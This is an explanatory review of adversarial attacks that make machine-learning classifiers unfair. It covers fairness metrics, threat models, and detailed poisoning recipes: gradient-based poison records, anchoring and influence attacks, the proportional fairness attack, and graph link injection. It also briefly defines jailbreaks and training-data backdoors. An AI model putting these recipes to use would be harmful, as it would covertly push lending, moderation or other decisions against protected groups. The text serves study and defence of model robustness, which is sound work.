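# Adversarial attacks that make AI systems unfair or toxic, and the defences against them

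## What does it mean to attack a model's fairness or make it toxic?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. As Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues observed in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020), most research in the field has looked at attacks on accuracy, such as spam that slips past a filter or a stop sign that a car's camera misreads. But an attacker can also try to make a model unfair or toxic. A bank's lending model can stay about as accurate as before while refusing far more good customers from one ethnic group. A chatbot that still answers questions well can produce abuse about that group when someone words a request in a particular way.

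Attacks on fairness mostly concern classifiers, and attacks that produce toxic content mostly concern generative models. A classifier takes a description of a case, such as a loan application, and returns one of a fixed set of labels, such as "approve" or "refuse". A generative model produces new content, such as text or images, that resembles its training data. The division is loose, because a filter that removes hateful posts is a classifier, and a language model can discriminate. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a similar division between predictive and generative AI.

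### Measuring unfairness

A protected group is a set of people who share a trait, such as sex or ethnicity, that decisions should not depend on. Deleting the trait from the data does not stop a model from treating groups differently, because other fields often predict the trait (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*). Auditors therefore compare outcomes across groups. In a lending example, Y = 1 means an applicant would repay a loan, Ŷ = 1 means the model approves the application, and A and B are two groups. Three measures of fairness are common in the literature.

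The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between the groups' rates of favourable decisions:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | B)|

The *equal opportunity gap* makes the same comparison among deserving people only, here those who would repay. It is the difference between the groups' true-positive rates:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, B)|

The *equalized odds gap* also takes in the false-positive rate, the share of undeserving people whom the model accepts. It is the larger of the two differences:

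max over y = 0, 1 of |P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, B)|

Fairlearn, a software library for measuring fairness, computes the last gap this way. Mehrabi and colleagues use "EOD" for the equal opportunity gap, while Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, use it for the equalized odds gap, so the two papers' EOD figures cannot be compared directly.

Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender could satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. This can happen without malice when the lender has little data on one group. Second, if the groups repay at different rates, parity rules out even a model that predicts every repayment correctly. Equal opportunity and equalized odds always permit that perfect model. Their weakness is that they require Y, and a lender never learns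 whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Parity is still used partly because of the law. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) chose to target a version of it because some countries have written that version into legal texts. It divides the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions by the other group's. Under the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, this ratio should be at least 80%.

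How far apart can the measures drift? Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, give an exact answer. If the same share π of each group would repay, and each gap keeps its sign (A's rate minus B's), then

parity gap = π × (opportunity gap) + (1 − π) × (false-positive gap)

The two terms on the right can cancel. Suppose half of each group would repay, and a model approves exactly the repayers in A and exactly the non-repayers in B. Both groups have a 50% approval rate, so the parity gap is zero, but the opportunity gap is 1, the largest possible. Rivas and Frank prove that a parity gap of zero is compatible with any opportunity gap, so an audit that measures only one gap can miss an attack on the other.

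### A loan example

Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 100 loan applicants, of whom 60 would repay and 40 would not. The table shows a lending model's decisions before and after an attack. The attack makes the model refuse 12 repayers in group B whom it had approved, and approve the 6 repayers in group A whom it had refused.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: repayers approved | 54 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
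| Group A: others approved | 6 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Group B: repayers approved | 48 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
| Group B: others approved | 2 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Accuracy | 87% | 84% |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Equalized odds gap | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| B's approval rate divided by A's | 0.83 | 0.58 |

The attack lowers accuracy by three points. On 200 decisions that is little more than chance variation (one standard error is about 2.4 points), so a bank that watched only accuracy would probably do nothing. But the opportunity gap has quadrupled, and a model that passed the four-fifths rule now fails it badly. Overall accuracy changes little because accuracy rises from 88% to 94% in group A while it falls from 86% to 74% in group B. A more careful attacker could keep overall accuracy at exactly 87% by turning only 6 of B's repayers into refusals,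 along with the same 6 approvals in A. The opportunity gap would still rise to 0.30.

Researchers design some fairness attacks to keep the model's accuracy close to normal. Solans and colleagues note that an attack is harder to detect when the loss of accuracy is small. In *Fairis*, a study of lenders who train a model together, Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026) define the attacker as maximising the disparity between groups while keeping accuracy within a set distance of normal. Other attacks are easier to notice. With as many poisoned records as clean ones, Chan and Tong's attack reduced the models' accuracy by 4 to 42 points, depending on the model and dataset, and a drop near the top of that range would be obvious. Monitoring accuracy will therefore catch some fairness attacks, but it can miss others.

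Group gaps have a blind spot too, since they record how many of B's repayers lost their loans and nothing about which ones. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a standard for individuals: people who are similar with respect to the task should receive similar treatment. Let d(x, y) be a distance between two applicants, from 0 (alike in everything relevant to credit) to 1, and let M(x) be the model's probabilities of approving and refusing applicant x. *Individual fairness* requires, for every pair,

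D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is a distance between probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision D can simply be the difference in the chance of approval, so two applicants 0.05 apart may differ by at most five percentage points. The hard part is d. Dwork and colleagues imagine that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, and they call justifying its availability one of the most challenging aspects of the framework. The attacks by Solans, Mehrabi, Chan and their co-authors all aim at group measures, for which a table of counts is enough.

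Most of those counts come from three public datasets. *Adult* holds census-style records (45,222 complete ones in Rivas and Frank's version), and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *COMPAS*, which the news organisation ProPublica compiled, describes criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the task is to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime within two years. *German credit* is a small set of credit profiles with 20 attributes each, and the task is to tell good credit risks from bad. Experimenters often use sex as the protected trait in all three datasets. Adult records it as one of two values.

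### Toxicity, and why it belongs with unfairness

Toxicity is content that people label, or a classifier scores, as hateful, abusive or demeaning. Explicit toxicity is open insult or threat. Implicit toxicity uses irony, metaphor or insinuation, often without an offensive word, so it is harder for a filter to catch. *Toxicity in Online Platforms and AI Systems* (Khapre, Mersha and colleagues, 2025) lists more than a dozen terms that researchers and companies use as near-synonyms for toxicity, from "flaming" and "incivility" to "misinformation", "discrimination" and "bias". Two studies that each report a toxicity rate may therefore have counted different things. The automatic scores behind many such rates can also be attacked.

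Language models learn from huge collections of text that contain abuse, so some toxicity appears even without an attacker. Khapre and colleagues add that people can bring it out deliberately with crafted prompts. These deliberate attacks are the security concern.

*Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a survey of AI governance (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), puts bias and misuse in one class because both harm outside parties once people put a model to use. A more practical reason to group unfairness with toxicity is that an average can hide either one. If a chatbot gives 10,000 replies and 100 are toxic, the 1% rate may look tolerable. But if all 100 are among the 500 replies that mention one religion, the rate is 20% for those replies and zero for the rest.

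Toxicity classifiers can also be unfair by the formulas above. If the favourable decision is to leave a post up and the deserving posts are the harmless ones, the equal opportunity gap is the difference between two groups in the share of their harmless posts that stay up. Khapre and colleagues report that moderation systems often contain biases that affect demographic groups unequally. An attacker who widened the gap would silence people with a filter meant to protect them, and the filter's overall accuracy might hardly change.

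A reader can judge a single text toxic, but a single refused loan does not show that a model is unfair, because unfairness is a gap between groups that appears only across many decisions. Papers on toxic output therefore tend to report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wants, while papers on fairness report how much the gap has grown.

### Who would attack, and why

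The most obvious motive is profit. Mehrabi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could bias credit or loan decisions for personal benefit. They also suggest that an attacker could make a government agency's model look unfair to destroy its credibility. Solans and colleagues add a third motive, which is harming a group for its own sake. In their example, a developer samples the training data of a tool for predicting reoffending so that the tool disadvantages certain people. Outsiders could also corrupt a model that learns from online surveys, even if only a minority of respondents are ill-intentioned.

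An attacker's motive affects whether they want the bias to be discovered. Someone who profits from biased loans needs the bias to stay hidden, while someone who wants to discredit an agency needs a journalist or an auditor to find it. Most of the technical work assumes the first kind of attacker and favours attacks that are hard to detect. With generative models, the attacker may be a user who wants the hateful text, or who wants to show the public that a company's product will write it.

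Both papers present these as scenarios, not recorded incidents. Their results are useful even if such attackers turn out to be rare. Solans and colleagues point out that human annotators can make systematic mistakes, for instance when labelling images of people with a certain skin colour, and an optimised attack gives a worst case for what the same number of honest errors could do.

### The threat model

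A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, what they know, what they can change and the resources they have. A claim that an attack or defence works means little without one.

Vassilev and colleagues recognise three goals for attacks on predictive AI: making a system unavailable, violating its integrity, and extracting private information. Their taxonomy has no separate class for fairness, but making a lending model discriminate fits their definition of an integrity violation, which is forcing a system to misperform and give the outputs the attacker wants. For generative AI they add misuse enablement, which is circumventing the restrictions a model's owner has placed on its output. This includes a *jailbreak*, a prompt that makes a safety-trained model produce what it was trained to refuse.

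Fairness attacks also differ in their goals. *Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks* (2022) distinguishes attackers who want to worsen some property of a model from those who want the victim to end up with a particular model chosen in advance. *PFAttack* (2024) concerns the more modest goal of cancelling a fairness mechanism, which leaves the model roughly as unfair as ordinary training would have made it.

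**Knowledge.** With *white-box* access, the attacker sees everything, including the model's parameters and gradients (which show how a small change in the input or the data would change the result). With *black-box* access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. *Gray-box* attacks lie between the two, but definitions vary between papers. Solans and colleagues call their weaker attacker black-box, although it has data from the same distribution as the victim's. It uses this data to train a *surrogate model*, designs the attack on the surrogate, and then tries it on the real target. Vassilev and colleagues list access to such data as a typical gray-box assumption. The hardest test of a defence is an *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of that defence, which Vassilev and colleagues treat as a form of white-box attack.

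What an attacker can do depends on which part of the system they can reach. An attacker who can add or alter training data can carry out *poisoning*. This is plausible for models that learn from the web, because some published datasets are only lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. An attacker who can reach only the inputs of a finished model is limited to *evasion*, which means altering an input so that the output changes. An attacker with access to the model file can change the parameters directly, which is a realistic worry when developers build on models trained by strangers. Anyone with an account can reach the prompt of a public chatbot.

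Some attacks require two of these kinds of control. A *backdoor* is behaviour that the attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a *trigger*, such as a word or a pattern. An attacker who plants a backdoor through the data needs control of the training set, and also needs control of the input to use it.

Attackers can also exploit *federated learning*, in which several parties train a shared model by sending updates to a central server while keeping their data to themselves. A dishonest participant has complete control over its own updates. *PFAttack* assumes this kind of insider, as do Trivedi and colleagues, whose participants are financial institutions.

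An attacker's **budget** is the limit on how much they can change or how often they can try. For poisoning, it is usually a share of the training data. *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (2023) assumes an attacker who controls a randomly chosen fraction of the examples, can replace them with anything, and knows the learning algorithm and all the other data. In federated learning, the budget is the share of participants the attacker controls, which is under 10% in *Attacks on fairness in Federated Learning* (2023). For evasion, it is the size of the change to the input. Rivas and Frank let an attacker change six numerical fields, including age and weekly working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations each, and hold every other field fixed. For prompts, the natural budget is the number of attempts.

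*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) observes that research often treats an attacker's knowledge and capabilities as either present or absent. Real attackers have partial access and limited patience, so an attack's budget deserves as much attention as its effect. Chan and Tong's version of the German credit dataset has 800 records. Their largest budget, one poisoned record for every clean one, would require an attacker to add 800 customer records to the bank's files unnoticed.

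## How can poisoned training data make a classifier unfair?

A classifier learns the rule that best fits its training records, so an attacker can influence that rule by adding records, without changing the software. It is hard to know which records to add, because a record has no effect until someone trains a model on it, and the same record can strongly affect one model and barely affect another. This kind of poisoning shifts decisions about ordinary applicants, whereas a backdoor takes effect only when the input contains a trigger.

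Researchers write the attacker's task as a problem with two levels. Let D be the clean training data, P the poison and θ the model's parameters:

outer level: choose P to maximise A(θ\*)

inner level: θ\* = the θ with the lowest training loss on D and P together

The bank solves the inner problem whenever it trains its model as usual. The attacker controls only P. A can be any quantity the attacker wants to increase, such as the demographic parity gap on a set of clean records. Trying every possible P is infeasible because there are about 10^85 ways to pick 50 poison records from a pool of 1,000, and each attempt requires retraining the model. The attacks below all look for a good P without that exhaustive search.

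### Following the gradient

Solans and colleagues use calculus to adjust the poison records. If the attacker can work out how A changes when one field of one record changes slightly, they can adjust the record in the direction that helps the attack, then repeat.

The parity gap itself is no good for this purpose. It depends on counts of approvals, so it stays flat while a record moves and then jumps when some applicant's decision flips. Solans and colleagues replace it with a smooth substitute. The attacker takes a clean validation set and gives everyone in it a false label, "approve" for the disadvantaged group and "refuse" for the advantaged group. The attacker then tries to make the model's error on those false labels as large as possible:

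A = Σ ℓ(x, approve) over the disadvantaged + λ Σ ℓ(x, refuse) over the advantaged

Here ℓ is the model's loss on one person, and λ, the ratio of the group sizes, stops the larger group from dominating. A model that has a very high loss on these labels rejects people in the disadvantaged group and approves people in the advantaged group.

The harder part is that the poison record x affects A only through training. For a linear classifier, which makes decisions from a weighted sum of the fields, the gradient is

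∇ₓA = −(∇ₓ∇_θ T)(∇²_θ T)⁻¹ ∇_θ A

where T is the training loss. The first factor measures how moving x changes its pull on the parameters. The second, an inverse matrix of second derivatives, converts that pull into an actual shift in the trained parameters. The third gives the effect of the shift on the attacker's objective. The formula works only if the trained parameters change smoothly as x moves. That is true of logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum into a probability, but not of a decision tree, which sorts people by a chain of yes-or-no questions.

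The attacker starts from a real record and flips its label, because at a record the model already classifies correctly, the gradient is close to zero and the record would never move. The attacker then takes a step along the gradient, moves any field that has left the range seen in the training data back inside it, retrains the model, and repeats until A has almost stopped growing. The attacker optimises multiple records one at a time. The range limits apply to each field separately, so they allow impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Solans and colleagues describe their attack as "only barely constrained" and leave stricter limits to later work.

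Solans and colleagues first tested the poisoning attack on ten artificial datasets of 2,000 records each, which differed in how far apart the groups were to begin with. The poisoned models were more unfair in every setting, and the effect was larger where the groups already differed a lot. Much of the increase came from undeserved approvals in the advantaged group. The disadvantaged group's rate of wrongful refusals fell a little, which the researchers attributed to the pressure to keep accuracy up.

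On COMPAS, by contrast, the attack raised both kinds of error: wrongful refusals for the disadvantaged group and undeserved favourable decisions for the advantaged one. Solans and colleagues compared a white-box attacker with one who designs the poison on a surrogate model. The white-box attack grew steadily stronger as they added poison. The surrogate attack was similarly effective until the poison reached about 20% of the samples. Beyond that it became erratic, sometimes making the model more unfair but also cutting accuracy enough to make the attack noticeable. They also ran a poisoning attack designed only to cause errors, which affected fairness far less.

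They also found that poison designed on logistic regression worked well against naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic classifier) and support vector machines, which, like logistic regression, separate the classes with a boundary. It had much less effect on decision trees and random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote. The attack may therefore have little effect if the attacker guesses the wrong type of model.

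### Mislabelled neighbours and group covariance

Mehrabi and colleagues proposed two attacks in the same year. One of them, the *anchoring attack*, needs no gradients. The attacker picks two real people as targets: someone in the advantaged group with a bad label, and someone in the disadvantaged group with a good one. The attacker then adds records close to each target, from the same group but with the opposite label. The training data now contains a cluster of advantaged people like the first target who supposedly repaid their loans, and a cluster of disadvantaged people like the second who supposedly did not. A model trained on this data shifts its decision boundary to fit these clusters.

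The attacker can pick targets at random or choose the person with the most close neighbours of the same group and label, so that the poison affects as many similar people as possible. The second method sounds more effective but may need more poison, because there are more genuine records to outweigh. In their experiments, Mehrabi and colleagues set the distance between poison and target to zero, so each poison record copied its target's fields but reversed the label. A bank that searched for exact duplicates would probably find such records quickly, though a small random offset would defeat that check.

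The *influence attack on fairness* goes back to gradients, with a different objective:

A = (ordinary classification loss) + λ × (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ)

In the second term, zᵢ is person i's group, z̄ is the average of z, and d(xᵢ) is the person's signed distance from the decision boundary, positive on the "approve" side. The sum is a covariance, which is large when members of one group tend to be far on the "approve" side and members of the other far on the "refuse" side. The attacker uses the weight λ to set the importance of unfairness relative to lost accuracy, and at low values the attack behaves much like an attack on accuracy. The attacker optimises only two records, a positive one from the advantaged group and a negative one from the disadvantaged group, and fills the budget with copies of them.

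In both attacks, the attacker runs an anomaly detector like one a careful bank might use after each round, and moves any suspicious record to the nearest point the detector would accept. Solans and colleagues did not take this precaution. It makes the poisoned records harder to filter out, provided the attacker has correctly guessed which detector the bank uses.

Mehrabi and colleagues compared the attacks on German credit, COMPAS and a survey of drug use, adding between 10% and 100% as much poisoned data as clean data. The influence attack widened the fairness gaps most. The anchoring attack beat the objective of Solans and colleagues in most cases, and an attack aimed at accuracy again had little effect on fairness. Mehrabi and colleagues put the Solans objective into their own optimiser instead of running the original procedure, so the comparison with that earlier work is indirect. They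 recommend the anchoring attack for someone who wants speed and a subtler effect, but admit that it offers no explicit control over how much accuracy is lost.

### What happens when labels follow the group

Chan and Tong wanted an attack that would also work on models without usable gradients. They start from the worst case, a classifier that uses only a person's group, approving everyone in group 1 and refusing everyone in group 0. Its demographic parity gap and equalized odds gap are both 1, the largest possible. They then ask what poison would make an ordinary model follow that rule, and they prove an answer for naive Bayes.

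A naive Bayes classifier computes a score for each possible label y and picks the label with the higher score. For a person with group s and other fields x₁ to x_K, the score is

P(Y = y) × P(S = s | Y = y) × P(x₁ | Y = y) × … × P(x_K | Y = y)

The model estimates each factor from counts in the training data. It is called "naive" because it treats the fields as independent once the label is known.

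Suppose the attacker adds only records whose label matches their group, positive in group 1 and negative in group 0. Chan and Tong compare the score for the label that matches the group with the score for the opposite label, and show how the ratio of the two scores changes as the amount of poisoned data grows without limit.

- The attacker balances the amounts so that the data hold equally many positives and negatives. The ratio of the first factors is then 1.
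- Among positives, the share from group 1 tends to 1, because every new positive comes from that group. Among negatives, the share from group 1 tends to 0. The ratio of the second factors therefore grows without limit, and the same argument works for group 0.
- The attacker picks the other fields so that they end up unrelated to the label. Drawing every field uniformly at random is enough. Their ratios all tend to 1.

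The product goes to infinity, so with enough poison the classifier classifies everyone by group membership. The proof does not give a useful estimate of how much poison is needed, and it applies to an attacker with an unlimited budget.

A small example shows when the number is low. It has 1,000 loan records, 500 in each group, whose other fields carry no information about repayment. Group 1 has 300 positives and 200 negatives, and group 0 has 275 positives and 225 negatives. The score for each label is then just the number of records with that group and label, so the model predicts the majority label in each group. Both majorities are positive, so the model accepts everyone and the parity gap is 0.

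Suppose an attacker adds 51 negative records to group 0, with their other fields drawn the same way as in the rest of the data. The group now has 276 negatives and 275 positives, and the model classifies everyone in it as negative.

| | Before | After 51 poison records |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1: positives, negatives | 300, 200 | 300, 200 |
| Group 0: positives, negatives | 275, 225 | 275, 276 |
| Decision for group 1 | accept all | accept all |
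| Decision for group 0 | accept all | refuse all |
| Demographic parity gap | 0 | 1 |
| Accuracy on the clean records | 57.5% | 52.5% |

Adding poison equal to about 5% of the clean data lowers accuracy by five points and widens the gap from its smallest value to its largest. The attacker didn't need to add poison to group 1, because the model was accepting that group anyway, or to balance positives and negatives. The theorem's conditions are sufficient for the result but not always necessary.

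Real data are harder to poison because the fields carry information about repayment. Suppose an applicant in group 0 has a steady job, and a steady job is twice as common among people who repay as among people who don't. The classifier now compares 275 × 2 with 225 plus the number of poison records, so the attacker needs 326 poison records to get this applicant refused, if the job statistics stay as they were. For an applicant whose fields favour repayment by ten to one, the attacker needs 2,526, which is two and a half times the clean dataset. The attacker can reduce the number by giving the poison records steady jobs too, and the practical attack relies on this. Once the data contain many people with steady jobs who supposedly did not repay, a steady job stops counting in an applicant's favour.

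### The Proportional Fairness Attack

In Chan and Tong's method, the attacker can read the whole training set and add records up to a budget, which is a fraction of the size of the clean data. The attacker adds the poisoned records in batches and follows these steps for each batch.

1. Train a surrogate model on the clean data plus the poison so far, and collect its predictions.
2. Choose which group the next batch will come from.
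3. Find the real people in that group whom the surrogate treats against the plan. In group 0 these are the people it accepts, and in group 1 the people it refuses. If there are none, make up records with random fields.
4. Copy a sample of them, set each copy's label equal to its group, and add the copies to the poison.

The third step matters most. The people in group 0 whom the model still accepts are those whose field values strongly favour acceptance, and mislabelled copies of them weaken that evidence. Chan and Tong prove for naive Bayes that each added copy raises the score of the label the attacker wants for that person and lowers the score of the other. The copies also look like real people because only the label differs from a real person's record.

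For the second step, Chan and Tong define each group's margin as the share of all records that are positive members of the group minus the share that are negative members. The disparity score is the distance between the two margins. The attacker calculates the score that would result from adding the batch to each group, and picks the group that gives the higher score.

As written, this rule always scores the two options equally. The difference between the margins equals the share of records whose label matches their group minus the share whose label does not, and every poison record's label matches its group, whichever group that is. In the example above, adding 51 poison records to either group raises the score from 0.05 to 0.096, but only those added to group 0 change any decision. The options can differ in score only if the margins come from the surrogate's predictions instead of the labels.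 Chan and Tong's verbal description, in which the surrogate's intermediate outputs guide the choice, suggests that they meant this.

The attacker repeats the procedure to get many candidate sets of poison (100 in the experiments), trains a model on each, and keeps the set whose model scores best on held-out data. The score adds the percentage change in unfairness to a weighted percentage change in accuracy, with an extra penalty if accuracy falls below the clean model's. Small weights give the attacker the most unfair model, while larger weights favour candidates that preserve accuracy.

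### Do the results support the claims?

Chan and Tong tested naive Bayes, logistic regression, decision trees and k-nearest neighbours, which labels a person by a vote among the most similar training records. They used the German credit, COMPAS and drug survey datasets, with sex as the protected trait. The paper's abstract describes injecting "a small fraction" of crafted points while "preserving generalizable performance", but in its table of results there are as many poisoned points as clean ones, so half the training data is fake.

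At that budget, the attack does make the models unfair. The parity gap rose by more than 0.5 in nine of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, and in four of them the equalized odds gap reached 1. But accuracy fell by more than 20 points in ten of the twelve combinations, including drops of about 41 points for naive Bayes and 24 to 28 points for logistic regression. The smallest drop was 4 points, for nearest neighbours on COMPAS, where the parity gap rose by only 0.11.

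The next table compares the attack with the random version of the anchoring attack at the same budget. The anchoring results are for the candidate that Chan and Tong selected for unfairness. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

| Model and dataset | Anchoring: accuracy | Anchoring: parity gap | Proportional: accuracy | Proportional: parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, German | −6.5 | +0.37 | −23.5 | +0.78 |
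| Logistic regression, drug survey | −14.5 | +0.39 | −24.4 | +0.79 |
| Logistic regression, COMPAS | −13.4 | +0.61 | −28.1 | +0.77 |
| Decision tree, German | −10.0 | −0.04 | −21.5 | +0.64 |
| Decision tree, drug survey | −13.2 | +0.03 | −20.5 | +0.58 |
| Decision tree, COMPAS | −1.7 | −0.06 | −30.6 | +0.78 |

The newer attack's main advantage is on decision trees, where the anchoring attack barely works and sometimes makes the model slightly fairer. A plausible reason is that a tree can isolate one cluster of mislabelled records and treat everyone else as before, while logistic regression has to move its whole boundary. Poisoned records spread over many real people are harder to isolate. The newer attack has less of an advantage on logistic regression. On COMPAS, the anchoring attack produced about four-fifths of the newer attack's increase in the parity gap with less than half the loss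 of accuracy, so an attacker who wanted to stay hidden might well prefer it. Chan and Tong's statement that their method has a "comparable or only slightly worse" effect on accuracy does not fit these numbers.

The falls in accuracy are larger than complete discrimination would require. Given the share of positives in each group, the rule "accept group 1, refuse group 0" would be about 62% accurate on German credit, 59% on the drug survey and 51% on COMPAS. Naive Bayes lost 41 points on German credit, so it would have had to start above 100% to end at 62%. It would have had to start at about 99% on the drug survey and about 93% on COMPAS, where models are usually right about two-thirds of the time. The poisoned naive Bayes models must therefore have ended up less accurate than a rule that is already as unfair as a classifier can be, and much of the lost accuracy did not help the attacker.

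Small poisoning budgets matter more in practice, and the paper plots results for them. Chan and Tong report that their attack affected fairness more than the alternatives at most budgets. With naive Bayes and logistic regression, the extra unfairness came with extra errors. They also tried choosing which records to copy by their true labels instead of the surrogate's predictions. On naive Bayes, this worked about as well at the small budgets the abstract emphasises, and the surrogate's advantage grew with the budget. The worked example shows that 5% poison can be enough when a model is nearly undecided about a group, but these experiments don't show how often real lending models are that close to undecided.

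The attacker in these tests also had good information. Chan and Tong list two topics for future work: surrogates that differ from the victim's model, and models trained to be fair, which have their own weaknesses. In the transfer tests by Solans and colleagues, the attack on trees was much weaker when the surrogate differed from the victim's model.

### Poisoning the links between people

A *graph neural network* can classify people using the links between them. It combines each person's data with data from the people they are linked to, then classifies the result. Companies can use such models for recommendations, and a lender could use one to compare a customer with similar customers. An attacker can target the links as well as the personal data, and adding a friendship is easier than falsifying a credit history.

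Hussain, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Inter-Group Link Injection Degrades the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, asked which links do the most harm. Their reasoning begins with the fact that most social networks connect similar people. In such a network, a link between people with different labels makes the model more likely to get both of them wrong, while a link between people with the same label makes errors rarer. The signed parity gap between groups 0 and 1 depends on those errors:

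gap = (FP₀ − FN₀)/n₀ − (FP₁ − FN₁)/n₁ + (difference in the groups' true rates of positives)

FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives in a group, and n is the group's size. Suppose the attacker links qualified people in group 1 to unqualified people in group 0. The links make the people in group 1 look less qualified, which raises FN₁, and the people in group 0 look more qualified, which raises FP₀. Both changes shift the gap in favour of group 0.

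Other links are less useful to the attacker. If the two people have different labels but belong to the same group, that group's false positives and false negatives both rise, and their effects tend to cancel. If they share a label but not a group, errors fall in both groups, and the direction of the net effect is unpredictable. Links among qualified members of a single group help that group, but more weakly.

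Hussain and colleagues illustrate the attack on a network of NBA players, where a model predicts whether each player has a high salary. Before the attack, the model predicts high salaries for 10 of 16 non-US players and 7 of 12 US players, a parity gap of 0.042. The attacker then links highly paid non-US players to low-paid US players. After the attack, the model predicts high salaries for 7 of 16 non-US players and 10 of 12 US players, a gap of 0.396 in favour of US players.

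The full experiments used two networks from Pokec, a Slovak social network, and one of computer science authors. On Pokec, the model predicts a user's field of work, and the groups are two regions. In one of the Pokec networks, adding 10% more links brought the parity gap to about 0.2 in favour of the group the model already favoured. A similar gap in favour of the other group required adding 20%. Accuracy did not drop significantly in any of the three networks, whereas a leading attack on accuracy cut it sharply but had little effect on fairness. The fairness attack still had a large effect when the attacker knew the true labels of only 10% of the users and guessed the rest with a surrogate model.

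That Pokec network has 617,765 links, so to add even ten per cent more, the attacker would have to create over 60,000 false friendships between the right kinds of people. Adding links widened the gap only up to a point, after which it shrank again, probably because people with so many links to the opposite class form a recognisable pattern of their own, which the model learns to classify correctly.

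In these experiments, links between groups made a network's predictions less fair when they joined people with opposite labels, although other researchers have suggested that links between groups make predictions fairer. Ordinary users could create the same pattern of links without an attacker.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, replaced the fixed recipe with a search. Their method, G-FairAttack, can add or remove links. At each step, the attacker uses a surrogate model to estimate how flipping each candidate link would change the parity gap and the model's ordinary loss on the training set. Each link's score is its effect on the gap minus a penalty for changing the ordinary loss. The attacker flips the link with the best score, retrains the surrogate and repeats the process. Testing every possible link is very slow on a large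 network, so the attacker considers only links near people whose predictions are easy to change.

Zhang and colleagues avoid gradients because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while a link can only be present or absent. In a step-by-step comparison on a Facebook network, their search widened the surrogate's gap in 28 steps and narrowed it in one. Metattack, a gradient attack that they adapted from attacks on accuracy, widened the gap in five steps and narrowed it in five.

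The surrogate is also designed for victims who train for fairness. The attacker doesn't know which of several fairness penalties such a victim uses, so the surrogate uses one that is at least as large as the common ones (for one of them, only under an extra assumption). Keeping this penalty low therefore keeps the others low too.

The table shows results averaged over three runs for an ordinary graph network and for one trained with a penalty on the parity gap. The attacker could flip up to 5% of the links, or up to 1% on Credit. Credit is a network of credit card users, where the model predicts default and the groups are based on age. On Facebook, the model predicts the type of education, and the groups are men and women.

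| Model | Network | Accuracy, before and after | Parity gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Facebook | 80.3% → 78.6% | 0.063 → 0.150 |
| Ordinary | Pokec | 61.5% → 61.8% | 0.084 → 0.062 |
| Ordinary | Credit | 69.8% → 69.6% | 0.106 → 0.109 |
| Fairness penalty | Facebook | 80.4% → 78.0% | 0.046 → 0.157 |
| Fairness penalty | Pokec | 65.2% → 65.5% | 0.016 → 0.078 |
| Fairness penalty | Credit | 68.2% → 67.8% | 0.015 → 0.023 |

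The attack more than doubled the gap on Facebook and lowered accuracy by about two points. It made the ordinary model fairer on Pokec, and its effect on that model on Credit was well within the variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues attribute its weakness on ordinary models to the surrogate, which imitates a fairness penalty that those models lack. The adapted Metattack was far stronger against an ordinary model. It raised the gap from 0.084 to 0.449 on Pokec, where accuracy fell by 1.4 points, and from 0.063 to 0.333 on Facebook, where accuracy fell by one point. It needed too much memory to run on Credit.

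The same tests included the linking strategy of Hussain and colleagues. On the ordinary model, it raised the Credit gap from 0.106 to 0.186 but lowered the Pokec gap from 0.084 to 0.025. This may be because of which group the links favoured. Hussain and colleagues chose which group's qualified members to link, and found it easier to deepen an existing disadvantage than to reverse it. Zhang and colleagues describe linking random pairs who differ in both class and group, which would mix links that favour one group with links that favour the other.

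A defender could look for the first attack by watching for a surge of links between people who differ in both label and group, because all of its links are of that kind. G-FairAttack changed a wider mix of links. On Facebook, about 20% of them joined people who differed in both label and group, and about 32% joined people who shared both, so a filter for one type of link would miss most of the changes.

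## Does training for fairness protect against poisoning?

A bank worried about biased data can train its model under a *fairness constraint*, which keeps a chosen gap between groups below a limit δ. This protects less than it seems to, because the bank can enforce the limit only on its training data, and a poisoning attacker has supplied part of that data. In some experiments, the constraint made the damage worse.

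### How a constraint gives the attacker leverage

Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, attacked logistic regression models trained to keep the equalized odds gap small. Their attacker knows the clean data, the type of model and the fairness constraint, but can poison the training set only by adding real records from a pool. In *adversarial sampling* the records keep their true labels, while in *adversarial labelling* the attacker may also flip the labels.

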